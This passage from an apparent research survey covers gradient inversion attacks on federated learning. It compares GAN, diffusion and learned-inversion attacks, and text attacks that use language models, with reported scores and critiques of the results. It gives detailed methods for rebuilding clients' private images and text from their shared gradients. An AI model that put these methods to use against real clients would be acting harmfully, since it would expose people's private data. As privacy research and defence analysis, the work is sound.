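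Whether CMA-ES outperforms the standard optimizer, Adam, depends on the generator. With a small DCGAN on 32×32 CelebA faces, Adam reached 13.7 dB and CMA-ES 11.5 dB. With the much larger BigGAN on 224×224 ImageNet photographs, CMA-ES reached 5.7 dB, while Adam reached 2.4 dB and recovered nothing useful except the class. Li and colleagues used CMA-ES for all the tests against defences.

In these tests, the client's model was an untrained ResNet-18 and each gradient came from a single image. On CelebA, the PSNR of the pixel-space attack by Geiping and colleagues fell to between 3 and 5 dB under noise, sparsification and Soteria, while GGL's stayed between 10 and 11 dB. Clipping changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it doesn't affect an attack based on cosine similarity. Under clipping, the pixel-space attack had the higher PSNR, at 12.7 dB compared with 11.2 for GGL, though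 GGL still had the better LPIPS.

On ImageNet, GGL's PSNR was between 5.7 and 6.7 dB. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey image scores at least 6 dB against any photograph, because no pixel can be off by more than 0.5. Unless Li and colleagues scaled the pixels differently, these reconstructions did not match the originals at the pixel level. However, their LPIPS scores of 0.52 to 0.59 were much better than the pixel-space attacks' 0.75 to 0.98.

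Li and colleagues report that GGL did not reproduce the person's face from the defended CelebA gradients, but it did produce a face with the right gender, hair style, hair colour, skin colour, head position and background colour. The client's model was classifying gender, so the attacker had that attribute from the label. On ImageNet, one reconstruction of a Bernese mountain dog left out the person standing with it, because photographs of that class rarely include people.

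Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023) later repeated the defence tests on 64×64 images in *GIFD*, and their results raise doubts about how much GGL uses the gradient. On ImageNet, GGL's PSNR was between 12.7 and 12.8 dB under all four defences, and between 12.8 and 13.4 dB in two tests without any defence. Such steady scores could mean that GGL is robust to damaged gradients, or that most of the image comes from the generator and the label, leaving little for a defence to damage. Replacing the gradient with pure noise can distinguish between these explanations.

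### GIFD: searching inside the generator

GGL searches only the generator's latent code, which is too restrictive, while GIAS searches all the weights, which is slow and involves a huge number of unknowns. Fang and colleagues' attack, GIFD, is a compromise that searches the generator's intermediate features.

A generator is a chain of layers. The first turns the code into a small set of features, each later layer refines them, and the last one outputs the image. The attacker proceeds as follows:

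1. Search for the best code, as in the first stage of GIAS.
2. Pass this code through the first part of the generator to get a set of features.
3. Adjust those features directly, using only the remaining layers to produce the image, until the gradient matches better.
4. Pass the adjusted features through the next layer and repeat.
5. Compare the results from all the layers and keep the image whose gradient matches best.

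Optimizing features closer to the generator's output allows more images, including ones that no input code could produce. However, Fang and colleagues found that features close to the output gave images that matched the gradient better but resembled the original less. They therefore stopped after nine of BigGAN's twelve intermediate stages and four of StyleGAN2's seven. They also limited how far the features could move at each stage by keeping the changes within an ℓ₁ ball, which means that their absolute values add up to no more than a fixed radius.

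Fang and colleagues compared five attacks on single 64×64 images, with an untrained ResNet-18 as the client's model. They used BigGAN for ImageNet and StyleGAN2 for the portraits in FFHQ. No attack received batch statistics.

| Attack | ImageNet PSNR | ImageNet LPIPS | FFHQ PSNR | FFHQ LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | 17.1 | 0.308 | 15.4 | 0.417 |
| Pixels (Yin and colleagues) | 16.5 | 0.330 | 14.9 | 0.450 |
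| GGL | 13.4 | 0.368 | 15.1 | 0.201 |
| GIAS | 17.5 | 0.254 | 20.2 | 0.127 |
| GIFD | 20.1 | 0.156 | 21.3 | 0.102 |

On ImageNet, GGL did worse than both pixel-space attacks, and GIAS gained only 0.4 dB over the better one, compared with almost 5 dB on faces. Fang and colleagues attribute the weaker ImageNet results to the dataset's greater variety and to BigGAN's many parameters, which make adjusting its weights a difficult search. A pretrained generator therefore doesn't always help much, even when it was trained on the right kind of images.

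A further test removed parts of GIFD to measure what each contributed. On ImageNet, searching only the code gave 13.9 dB. Also searching the features raised this to 18.6 dB, with no limit on how far they could move. Choosing the layer with the best gradient match added 0.8 dB, and limiting how far the features could move added another 0.6 dB. About three quarters of the improvement came from searching beyond the images that the code can produce. The short code makes the search manageable but excludes much of the detail that would identify a particular photograph.

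GIFD was also faster than GIAS. In a test on batches of four, it took 908 seconds, compared with 1,361 for GIAS and 727 for the pixel-space attack. An attacker can store a gradient and work on it later, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, speed matters less than quality.

GIFD's lead over GIAS shrank quickly as batches grew. For a single ImageNet image, GIFD scored 20.6 dB and GIAS 17.1. For batches of 32, GIFD scored 13.8 dB, GIAS 13.6 and the pixel-space attack 12.1. Fang and colleagues say large batches remain a major challenge.

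Under the four defences, GIFD had the highest PSNR on ImageNet, from 13.3 dB with noise to 18.9 dB with clipping. On faces with noise, GGL scored higher, with 14.9 dB to GIFD's 13.7 dB. Fang and colleagues explain that the noise had destroyed too much information for a detailed reconstruction. GGL still produced clear, well-formed faces that scored fairly well but were quite different from the originals, so its higher PSNR in this case did not mean that more had leaked.

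The client's network can matter more than the attacker's prior. The pixel-space attack reached 22.8 dB without a generator against a plain convolutional network, while GIFD reached 20.1 dB against ResNet-18 and only 16.0 dB against VGG-16.

*Enhancing Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning via Hierarchical Feature Optimization* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends GIFD with a method for matching the client's labels to the generator's when the two use different sets of classes. GIFD tolerates mismatched data better than the earlier attacks do, but *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that GIFD still requires a GAN that is informative about the client's images.

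### When the generator helps and when it does harm

The GIAS, GGL and GIFD papers each tested a new attack under conditions their authors chose. Du and colleagues, who proposed no new attack, compared pixel-space and latent-space attacks under a wider range of conditions. Their latent-space attack followed the two stages of GIAS, with a DCGAN for the small CIFAR images and BigGAN for ImageNet. The client's model was again an untrained ResNet-18.

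One test varied the number of local training steps the client took before sending its update. Every step used the same full batch, which had four images for CIFAR-10 and eight for CIFAR-100. The table gives LPIPS, where lower values mean closer reconstructions.

| Local steps | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
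| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

With a single step, the generator made the results several times worse. The gradient of a few small images on an untrained network contains enough information for a pixel-space attack to recover them almost exactly, so a prior adds little. The results probably got worse because the latent-space attack starts from an approximation and has to remove the generator's errors by adjusting millions of weights, which it does only partly.

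Both attacks got worse as the number of steps grew, but the pixel-space attack got worse faster. By six steps, the attack using the generator did better on both datasets. By then, both attacks had failed by the standard of Du and colleagues, who treat an image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognizable. In this table, the attack using the generator succeeded where the pixel-space attack failed in only one case, CIFAR-10 with two steps.

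The LPIPS cutoff of 0.1 is strict. GIAS scored 0.30 in the ImageNet experiments by Jeon and colleagues, and GIFD scored 0.16 on ImageNet, so both would count as failures. LPIPS values depend on image size and the network used to compute them, and a cutoff chosen for small CIFAR images may not suit larger ones. The conclusion that both attacks in the table failed depends on the cutoff, although their ranking does not.

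Du and colleagues got similar results when the client split its data into mini-batches and took one step on each. With one mini-batch of CIFAR-10 images, the pixel-space attack scored 0.017 and the latent-space attack 0.067. With three, the latent-space attack did better, scoring 0.083 compared with 0.106 for the pixel-space attack. With ten, both scored about 0.14. Telling the attacker the mini-batch size made little difference to either attack.

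In another test, Du and colleagues kept to a single step and varied the amount of data, raising the resolution of a single image from 32×32 to 512×512 and, separately, the batch size from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-100. The attacks generally worked well below a resolution of 64×64 and a batch size of 30. Beyond that, the latent-space attack did better than the pixel-space ones. They attribute this to the smaller search space and the realism that the generator guarantees. For the high-resolution images, the attacker's BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, the same dataset the attacked images came from, so this advantage depends on the most demanding kind of pretrained prior.

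These results fit those of Jeon and colleagues, who found that the generator helped with batches of four. They used 64×64 ImageNet images, so each batch had four times as many unknown pixels as the CIFAR-10 batches, and more varied contents. A generator is most useful when the gradient no longer determines the image but still contains enough information to choose among the generator's candidates.

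The latent-space attack could miss the private details of an image even when it scored well. When Du and colleagues attacked photographs of clocks, the reconstructions had the right outline but not the right time. Reconstructions also lost numbers and written text. The pixel-space attack failed in the same way, although it used batch statistics and a smoothness penalty. Du and colleagues suggest that the gradient mostly reflects the features of a category, and that the generator has likewise learned what clocks look like in general.

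An attack that uses a generator can also fail to determine where the parts of an image belong. In November 2026, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* applied GIAS to vision transformers that clients fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so the gradient reveals much less. From different starting points, the attack produced different images with their patches in the wrong places, although all of them matched the gradient closely.

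Changing the model rather than the prior largely solved this problem. The server added trainable position codes to the transformer's layers before training, and the gradients of these codes indicated where each patch belonged. On CIFAR-10, this raised the PSNR of GIAS by 10.1 dB. That is more than five times the generator's gain over pixels in the original ImageNet experiments, although the two gains are not directly comparable because the networks and datasets differ. The attack is not purely passive, since the server chooses the architecture, but it does so openly and the clients train the model as usual.

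## How do attacks use diffusion models and auxiliary datasets?

A diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, so an attacker can use the client's gradient to correct the image at each step, whereas a GAN produces an image in a single pass and the attacker can steer it only by changing its input, internal features or weights. An attacker who has images similar to the client's can also train a network for the attack, either to clean up the output of an existing attack or to turn gradients directly into images.

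### Steering a diffusion model with the gradient

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. Its developers mix a clean image x₀ with random noise ε and train the network to predict the noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As t increases, αₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the image fades and the noise takes over. Given the network's prediction ε̂, anyone can solve this equation for an estimate of the clean image:

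x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

Suppose αₜ is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is 1. The mixed value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean pixel is (1 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, close to the true 0.5. To generate a new picture, the user starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, mixes slightly less noise back in, and repeats until no noise is left.

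Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Diffusion Model Safe?*, attacked gradients by fine-tuning a pretrained diffusion model, which means changing its weights, much as the second stage of GIAS changes a GAN's. A largely overlapping team, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, later criticized this approach. They wrote that fine-tuning is slow, can overfit, needs a model trained on images like the target, and gives no pixel-level guidance. Their new attack leaves the weights alone and steers the sampling instead. It uses Bayes' rule in a form suited to small steps:

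∇ log p(xₜ | g) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(g | xₜ)

The diffusion model supplies ∇ log p(xₜ), the direction that makes the noisy image more plausible. The attacker has to supply ∇ log p(g | xₜ), the direction that makes the observed gradient more likely. This is awkward, because xₜ is full of noise and the client computed its gradient on a clean image. The attack therefore tests the current estimate x̂₀ instead. At each noise level, the attacker does the following:

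1. Predict the noise in xₜ and compute the estimate x̂₀.
2. Run x̂₀ through the client's model to get the gradient it would have produced.
3. Measure the distance between that gradient and g, and work backwards to find the change in xₜ that would reduce it fastest.
4. Take the usual diffusion step, but replace part of its random noise with a push in that direction.

The length of the push matters because the denoiser works well only on images with the amount of noise it was trained to remove. In n dimensions, random noise with standard deviation σ almost always has a length close to √n · σ, so the attack makes its push exactly √n · σ long. For a 256×256 colour image, n is 196,608 and the length is about 443σ. The guidance rate sets how much of the random noise the push replaces. In tests on faces, a rate of 0.2 gave the best PSNR, 41.1 dB, compared with 26.9 dB at 0.01 and 35.6 dB at 0.8.

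Using x̂₀ is an approximation, since many clean images could have led to the same xₜ and x̂₀ is roughly their average. Computing the gradient of this average image gives a different result from averaging the gradients of the individual images. Meng and colleagues bound this error and prove that the gradient distance falls at every step. The second proof assumes that the distance is strongly convex in the image, so that it has a single minimum, but deep networks do not generally satisfy this assumption. Li and colleagues, for example, found many local minima when they searched a GAN's codes.

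### What the guided attack recovers

The attacker needs the gradient, the client's model and a pretrained diffusion model. Meng and colleagues state that the diffusion model's training data need not resemble the client's images. They used a public diffusion model trained on FFHQ portraits to attack single 256×256 images from CelebA (faces), LSUN (scenes) and ImageNet.

Against a small network with two convolutional layers, the attack reached a PSNR of 41.1 dB on CelebA and 26.0 dB on LSUN. So it can recover scenes using a model trained only on faces, but much less accurately than it recovers faces. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because the reported mean squared error corresponds to a PSNR of about 39 dB, but the reported PSNR is 27.4 dB.

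The client's network mattered more than the match between datasets. Against ResNet-18, the attack reached only 10.8 dB on CelebA, 10.0 dB on LSUN and 13.5 dB on ImageNet, so it failed even on faces. Most experiments with GANs used ResNet-18. GIFD reached 21.3 dB against it on portraits, although those images had one sixteenth as many pixels.

Meng and colleagues propose a measure of this vulnerability, RV, which describes how strongly a network's gradient changes when its input changes. ResNet-18 had an RV of 0.17, and the five other networks had values from about 9 to 53. They write that a higher RV consistently goes with better reconstructions. Their results support this when ResNet-18 is compared with the other five networks, but not when those five are compared with each other. On CelebA, the network with the highest RV reached 43.4 dB, while one with an RV of 8.7 reached 45.1 dB.

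The comparison with earlier attacks used faces and the small convolutional network, so the diffusion model matched the target images and the client's network was easy to attack. The table gives PSNR in decibels. "Noisy" means the client added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the level Li and colleagues used to test GGL.

| Attack | Clean, 1 image | Clean, batch of 4 | Clean, batch of 8 | Noisy, 1 image |
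|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | 17.1 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| GIAS | 13.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| GGL | 17.5 | – | – | 13.9 |
| GIFD | 20.1 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuned diffusion | 29.4 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| Guided diffusion | 41.1 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 15.0 |

With a clean gradient from a single image, guided diffusion reconstructed the image almost exactly and led GIFD by 21 dB. With a batch of eight, its lead was less than 2 dB. Gu and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier guided-diffusion attack only on batches of one image, which Carletti and colleagues criticize as unrealistic for practical federated learning.

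### Why noise is still a problem for the guided attack

Meng and colleagues designed the attack for noisy gradients, hoping that a model trained to remove noise from images would also cope with noise in gradients. But the two kinds of noise are different. The image that best matches a noisy gradient is distorted, so a search that follows the gradient closely will produce a distorted image.

In experiments by Meng and colleagues, the reconstruction first approached the client's image and then moved away from it, towards the distorted one. They explain that the diffusion model keeps the intermediate images smooth for a while but cannot counteract the noise in the later steps.

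The reported 15.0 dB comes from the best intermediate step, found by comparing each step with the private image. A real attacker can't make this comparison, so they wouldn't know when to stop. The lead over GGL was only 1.1 dB and could disappear if the attacker stopped at a different step.

Even the best-step scores fell quickly as noise increased. PSNR dropped from 28.0 dB at a noise variance of 0.0001 to 24.1 dB at 0.001, 15.0 dB at 0.01 and 9.0 dB at 0.1. Laplacian noise of the same variance gave nearly the same results, so the amount of noise mattered much more than its type. Light noise is therefore a weak defence against guided diffusion, but at the noise level earlier papers tested, the attack recovers only a rough likeness.

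### GUIDE: cleaning up another attack's output

In *GUIDE*, Carletti and colleagues use a diffusion model for the narrower task of correcting errors in reconstructed images. They observed that gradient inversion attacks on large batches often produce noisy approximations of the client's images. A network can learn to correct these errors if they follow a pattern.

The attacker takes a batch from the surrogate dataset and computes the update a client would have sent for it. They run an existing attack on this update and pair each reconstructed image with its original. After repeating this for many batches, they train a denoiser on the pairs to turn the damaged reconstructions into the originals. To attack a real client, they run the same attack on the client's update and pass the results through the denoiser.

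In a guided attack, the diffusion model starts from pure noise and the gradient corrects every step, whereas GUIDE's denoiser starts from another attack's reconstruction and never uses the gradient. *GUIDE* allows for denoising in the middle of an attack, but in its experiments the denoiser runs after the gradient search, so no later step checks whether the cleaned image still matches the client's gradient. The denoiser may restore a detail that the attack had blurred, or add one that is merely common in the surrogate data.

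Carletti and colleagues tested GUIDE with two existing attacks. One of these, the Cocktail Party Attack, treats the gradient of a fully connected layer as a mixture of signals, separates it into the features of individual images, and then searches for images with those features. The client computed one gradient on up to 256 ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, using a pretrained VGG-16. The surrogate images came from ImageNet's validation set and the client's from its test set, so the two sets matched very closely. The attacker collected 106,008 training pairs and blended the output of a diffusion model with that of a simpler convolutional denoiser.

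For batches of 256, PSNR rose from 12.4 to 14.8 dB, while SSIM barely changed. Of the two perceptual scores, LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54, but DreamSim improved from 0.60 to 0.44. Lower is better for both. DreamSim is a newer distance based on vision models that its developers tuned to human judgements of similarity. Carletti and colleagues argue that DreamSim is the better guide here because the cleaned images look more like the originals. They may be right, but their preference could also be influenced by knowing which score favoured their method. The improvement in PSNR is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the choice between perceptual scores.

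Denoising also saved time. The Cocktail Party Attack normally runs for 25,000 iterations, but 8,000 iterations plus denoising gave a better PSNR (14.2 dB) and DreamSim (0.50) than the full attack without denoising.

The second attack, ROG, first searches for 32×32 versions of the images and then enlarges them with a general-purpose restoration network. GUIDE replaces this network with a diffusion model trained on ROG's 32×32 reconstructions. The clients trained a ResNet-18 on 128×128 faces for five local epochs in batches of 16, and the surrogate data consisted of other people's faces from the same dataset. All four scores improved, including PSNR, which rose from 17.8 to 19.5 dB, and DreamSim, which fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Carletti and colleagues write that some faces may have become recognizable.

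The attacker can prepare for a known defence by applying it to the surrogate updates before collecting the pairs. Carletti and colleagues did this for two methods of compressing updates. When clients kept only the largest 5% of the entries, GUIDE lowered ROG's DreamSim score from 0.59 to 0.30, so this defence had almost no effect on the final result. When clients rounded each entry to a 3-bit code, GUIDE lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.53.

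With noise, however, the effect of denoising depended on the noise level. Denoising still improved the Cocktail Party Attack's PSNR from 12.1 to 13.3 dB at a noise level of 0.0001, but reduced it from 11.0 to 10.4 dB at 0.001, because the attack's output retained too little of the original image for the denoiser to restore.

### Learning to Invert: from gradient to image in one pass

A network that can learn to correct an attack's output may also be able to replace the attack. In *Learning to Invert*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the attacker uses auxiliary images to train a network to predict images from their gradients. The attacker then feeds a client's observed gradient into the network, which outputs the reconstructed images without any search.

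For a batch, the network outputs several images at once, and their order is arbitrary because the gradient of a batch doesn't depend on it. The training loss therefore compares the outputs with the true images in every possible order and counts only the best match. Gradients can also be too long to use as input, since a large language model's gradient may have 100 million entries or more. Wu and colleagues shorten them by randomly assigning each entry to one of a smaller number of bins and summing each bin.

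The network has no explicit prior, such as a smoothness penalty, and learns what images look like from the auxiliary data. Wu and colleagues trained it to minimize the squared error, for which the ideal output is the average of all the images that could have produced the gradient, weighted by their probability. The network therefore tends to blur details that the gradient leaves uncertain.

The attacker adapts to a defence by applying it to the auxiliary gradients during training. For example, if clients send only the sign of each gradient entry, the attacker trains the network on signs. An attack that matches gradients would need a new distance measure suited to signs, and a poor choice can ruin the attack.

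Wu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker had the 50,000 training images as auxiliary data and tried to reconstruct 1,000 test images, which come from the same distribution. The client used LeNet, with 15,000 parameters, or ResNet-20, with 270,000. The table gives the mean squared error for single images, where lower means a closer reconstruction. Pruning removed 99% of the gradient's entries, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

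| Client's network | Defence | Pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | GIAS | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| LeNet | Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| LeNet | Pruning | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| LeNet | Noise | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-20 | None | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-20 | Signs only | 0.154 | 0.099 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20 | Pruning | 0.171 | 0.238 | 0.023 |
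| ResNet-20 | Noise | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.021 |

GIAS was the most accurate attack on LeNet without a defence. In every other case, Learning to Invert had the lowest error, often by a wide margin. An error of 0.012 corresponds to about 19 dB.

Part of this margin arises because blurry images have lower error than detailed but wrong ones. The pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a network that returned the average image whatever the gradient would have an error of about 0.06. The two older attacks produced detailed but wrong images, and most of their results against defenses are worse than that. The errors for Learning to Invert are well below 0.06, however, so its network extracted information about individual images from the damaged gradients.

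The sign defence on LeNet shows how much auxiliary data can contribute. The defence leaves one bit per parameter, about 15,000 bits in total, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. The update therefore has too few bits to distinguish all possible images of this size, but it can narrow down the choice among realistic ones.

On ResNet-20, the attack did better with only the gradient's signs (0.013) than with the full, undefended gradient (0.018). Anyone who has the full gradient can compute its signs, so an ideal attack would never do worse with the full gradient. The network must have failed to use some of the information in the full gradient, and a better-designed one could probably recover more.

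### How training, batches and architecture affect it

Guo and colleagues tested Learning to Invert on clients with different networks, datasets and batch sizes, and on models at different stages of training. Larger batches, higher resolutions and more complicated networks made the attack perform worse, as they do with attacks that match gradients.

Gradient matching works less well on a trained model, which Guo and colleagues attribute to different images producing more similar gradients. Learning to Invert was not affected by how far the client's model had been trained, but Guo and colleagues do not explain why. A plausible reason is that the attacker trains the inversion network on gradients from the same model, so it can learn to pick out small differences that barely change a fixed distance measure.

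Guo and colleagues still consider the attack a minor threat. They argue that a server may not know the distribution of its clients' data, and that the reconstructions are unsatisfactory even when the auxiliary data match that distribution. Wu and colleagues recommend the attack as a baseline and a diagnostic tool for measuring leaks. The two groups disagree partly about purpose, since a tool for testing a defence can be useful even if few real attackers could assemble the data it needs.

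### Gradient Inversion Transcript: copying the client's architecture

*Learning to Invert* uses the same simple kind of network regardless of the client model's architecture. Chen and Liu (2025) argue in *Gradient Inversion Transcript* that the inversion network should instead mirror the client's model, because the gradient comes from a known calculation that runs backwards through that model's layers.

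The idea is easiest to follow with one neuron per layer. A layer's weight gradient is its error term multiplied by its input. Suppose the attacker knows that a layer's output is 2 and that the next layer's weight gradient is 6. The next layer's error term is then 6 / 2 = 3. If the weight between the two layers is 0.5 and the activation function has a slope of 1, the current layer's error term is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the current layer's weight gradient is 4.5, its input must be 4.5 / 1.5 = 3. This input is the previous layer's output, so the attacker can repeat the calculation until they reach the data.

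In Chen and Liu's paper, the attacker doesn't know the client's weights, so the inversion network learns them from examples. For large models, exact division becomes slow and numerically unstable, so they replace each step with a small network that learns to perform it.

These attacks also assume a different attacker from the honest-but-curious server. The attacker hacks the connection to one client, sends that client chosen data and records the gradients it returns. The attacker then trains the inversion network on these pairs of data and gradients, and uses it against other clients too. This requires neither labels nor the model's parameters, but the attacker has to interfere with a client, which a passive server does not.

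With 10,000 training pairs, the new attack reached 20.4 dB on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, compared with 19.2 dB for Learning to Invert. Its advantage was only 0.2 dB with a ResNet on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but 1.9 dB with a vision transformer on ImageNet. The ImageNet reconstructions were still poor, with LPIPS scores of about 0.84 to 0.85. After hours of training, both attacks took a few milliseconds per image, while gradient matching took at least 25 minutes.

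The output of a learned attack can also serve as the starting image for gradient matching. Chen and Liu tried this with the pixel-space attack by Geiping and colleagues, assuming also that the attacker can query clients repeatedly. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the pixel-space attack reached 10.8 dB on its own, 20.5 dB when it started from the output of Learning to Invert, and 31.3 dB when it started from the output of Gradient Inversion Transcript. The gradient therefore contained enough information for a close reconstruction, but the search needed outside knowledge to start near enough to find it. On ImageNet, the same combination reached only 16.8 dB with a ResNet and 17.2 dB with a vision transformer.

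The size of these gains depends on how well the older pixel-space attack was set up. Chen and Liu measured an error of 0.082 for that attack on single CIFAR-10 images with LeNet, almost four times the 0.022 that Wu and colleagues measured in a similar test.

An inversion network learns from gradients computed on one version of the global model, but the model changes in every round. Chen and Liu measured the effect of this mismatch by training clients separately and attacking one with a network trained on another. After 20 epochs on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the error rose from 0.010 to 0.017 for their attack and from 0.015 to 0.023 for Learning to Invert. After 20 epochs on 10,000 images, the errors were 0.034 and 0.036, respectively. A server that knows the current weights can avoid the mismatch by training a new inversion network, which took Wu and colleagues about an hour and a half for CIFAR-10.

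### Text and public language models

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker cannot adjust a token slightly the way they can adjust a pixel's colour. Most attacks therefore search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and then replace each result with the nearest real token. This often recovers many of the right words but in the wrong order.

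The LAMP attack (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2, a public language model, to score how natural a candidate text is. It alternates between adjusting the embeddings to match the gradient and trying edits such as swapping two words or moving a phrase. It keeps an edit if the combined score for gradient match and fluency improves. GPT-2 plays the same role as the smoothness penalty in an image attack but contains far more knowledge.

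Wu and colleagues tested how much knowledge of language an attacker needs. They trained one version of Learning to Invert on real sentences and another on strings of words drawn at random according to their frequency. They compared both with TAG, an attack that searches over embeddings without a language model. The attacks targeted two clients, one training a BERT classifier on CoLA, a collection of short sentences, and the other training a small language model on 16-token passages from WikiText. The table gives the percentage of tokens each attack put in the right position.

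| Client's data | Defence | TAG | Trained on random words | Trained on real sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | None | 8.4 | 52.0 | 61.9 |
| CoLA | Noise | 5.1 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| WikiText | None | 74.1 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| WikiText | Noise | 64.3 | 90.3 | 82.5 |

Training on real sentences helped recover text from CoLA gradients, especially noisy ones. TAG recovered about half of the words from undefended gradients, as measured by word overlap, but only 7% of the word pairs. Training on real sentences raised the share of pairs to 44%, so most of the improvement was in word order.

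On WikiText, the attacker did better without real sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that language modelling leaks more in general because its labels are the text itself, and labels are easy to recover from gradients. With this much leakage, the attacker only needs to know which words are common. TAG recovered the WikiText passages perfectly when the client sent only the signs of its gradients, but it didn't do so on CoLA. Wu and colleagues attribute the perfect recovery to a chance match between that defence and TAG's distance measure.

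Assuming that the attacker has a public language model is much weaker than assuming an image generator matched to the client's data. To use GPT-2, the attacker only has to know that the client writes in English, and the same model works for emails, product reviews and chat messages. A face generator needs a dataset of faces, and attacking chest X-rays requires a different dataset. The closest image counterpart is the portrait-trained diffusion model that recovered scenes, but this generality reduced reconstruction quality by about 15 dB.

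A general language model also helps less in recovering the content of a private text. "The doctor called the patient" and "the patient called the doctor" contain the same words and are about equally fluent, so the attacker can tell which one the client wrote only from the gradient. A fluency score helps least with names, numbers and unusual phrases, which are often the most sensitive parts. For specialized text, such as clinical notes full of abbreviations, the attacker might need a language model trained on similar notes, which is about as hard to get as a matched generator for medical scans.

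## How much of a reconstruction comes from the gradient?

A generator can produce a convincing picture whatever the client's image looked like. Researchers who want to know what leaked therefore have to separate what the gradient contributed from what the generator and the label contributed.

The same problem arises in split computing, where a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, warn that an attacker who uses a generator to invert the features of a husky photo may get a different kind of dog. The generator adds content typical of dogs but unrelated to the one in the photo.

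*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes an attack that guides the search with a generative model trained on outside data. It reports sharp, realistic reconstructions that match the target class, even when the gradient is noised, clipped or sparsified. An attack that ignored the gradient and generated a good image of the right class would also have these properties, so they don't show how much the gradient leaked.

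### Replacing the gradient with noise

Guo and colleagues tested this directly on GGL, the attack that searches only a generator's latent code. The client's network was a ResNet-18, and the attacker used CMA-ES to search the latent code of a BigGAN pretrained on ImageNet. They gave the attacker the correct labels, reasoning that other methods can recover labels from the gradient.

They first found that GGL's reconstructions looked about equally good under conditions that make pixel-space attacks much worse. They increased the batch size from 1 to 64, attacked trained as well as untrained networks, let the client train for up to five local epochs, and put up to four images with the same label in a batch. Such consistent quality is suspicious because the gradient of 64 images reveals much less about each one than the gradient of a single image does.

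Guo and colleagues then replaced the real gradient with random Gaussian noise and ran the attack again. The search now looked for a code whose image would produce a gradient resembling the noise, so the code it chose had nothing to do with the client's photograph. The attack still produced images of the right class because the attacker still gave the generator the label.

For GGL on ImageNet, most of the reconstruction came from the label and the generator. This helps explain why Fang and colleagues measured nearly the same PSNR for GGL under four different defences.

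The experiment does not show that GGL gets nothing from the gradient. Guo and colleagues judged the results by eye because they considered PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS unsuitable for an attack that recovers only the kind of image, so they did not measure whether the real gradient brought the result closer to the client's photograph than noise did. In the earlier tests by Li and colleagues, GGL matched the hair colour, head position and background colour of private portraits, none of which can be inferred from the gender label. Repeating those tests with noise in place of the gradients would show how often such matches happen by chance.

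The result also depends on the generator. When Guo and colleagues used the same ImageNet generator to attack CIFAR-100 images, the reconstructions were not even the right kind of image.

### When the kind of content is private

Guo and colleagues conclude that users who do not mind revealing the kind of content in their images need not worry about attacks like GGL. But many users want to keep the kind of content private. If an attacker learns from a hospital's update that a patient's scan belongs to the class "malignant tumour", this harms the patient even if the attacker cannot recover the scan.

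In a real attack, the server would usually get this label from the gradient, so the gradient does leak what kind of thing the image shows. But the label is only about 10 bits of information, enough to pick one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the server has it before the image search begins. The server learns nothing more about the patient from a generated scan of a typical tumour, although the scan may look like a much more serious leak. Jeon and colleagues suggest that clients defend themselves by making the label hard to recover, because a generator that produces images of a chosen class then loses much of its advantage.

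Inexact reconstructions can also reveal more than a label. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes an attack on decentralized federated learning that can produce many candidate solutions, only one of which is correct. Some incorrect candidates were obvious failures, but many closely resembled the training images. An attack can therefore compromise privacy without recovering the exact image, although a realistic image doesn't prove that there was a leak.

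### The clock with the wrong time

Du and colleagues argue that privacy often depends on a few key details rather than overall similarity. In their clock photographs, for example, neither the pixel-space nor the latent-space attack recovered the time. In the photographs with numbers or text, both attacks recovered only the background.

Du and colleagues blame both the gradient, which mostly reflects the features of a category, and the generator, which has learned only what clocks generally look like. A network that recognizes clocks has to respond to a dial whatever time it shows, so its gradient may contain little information about the position of the hands.

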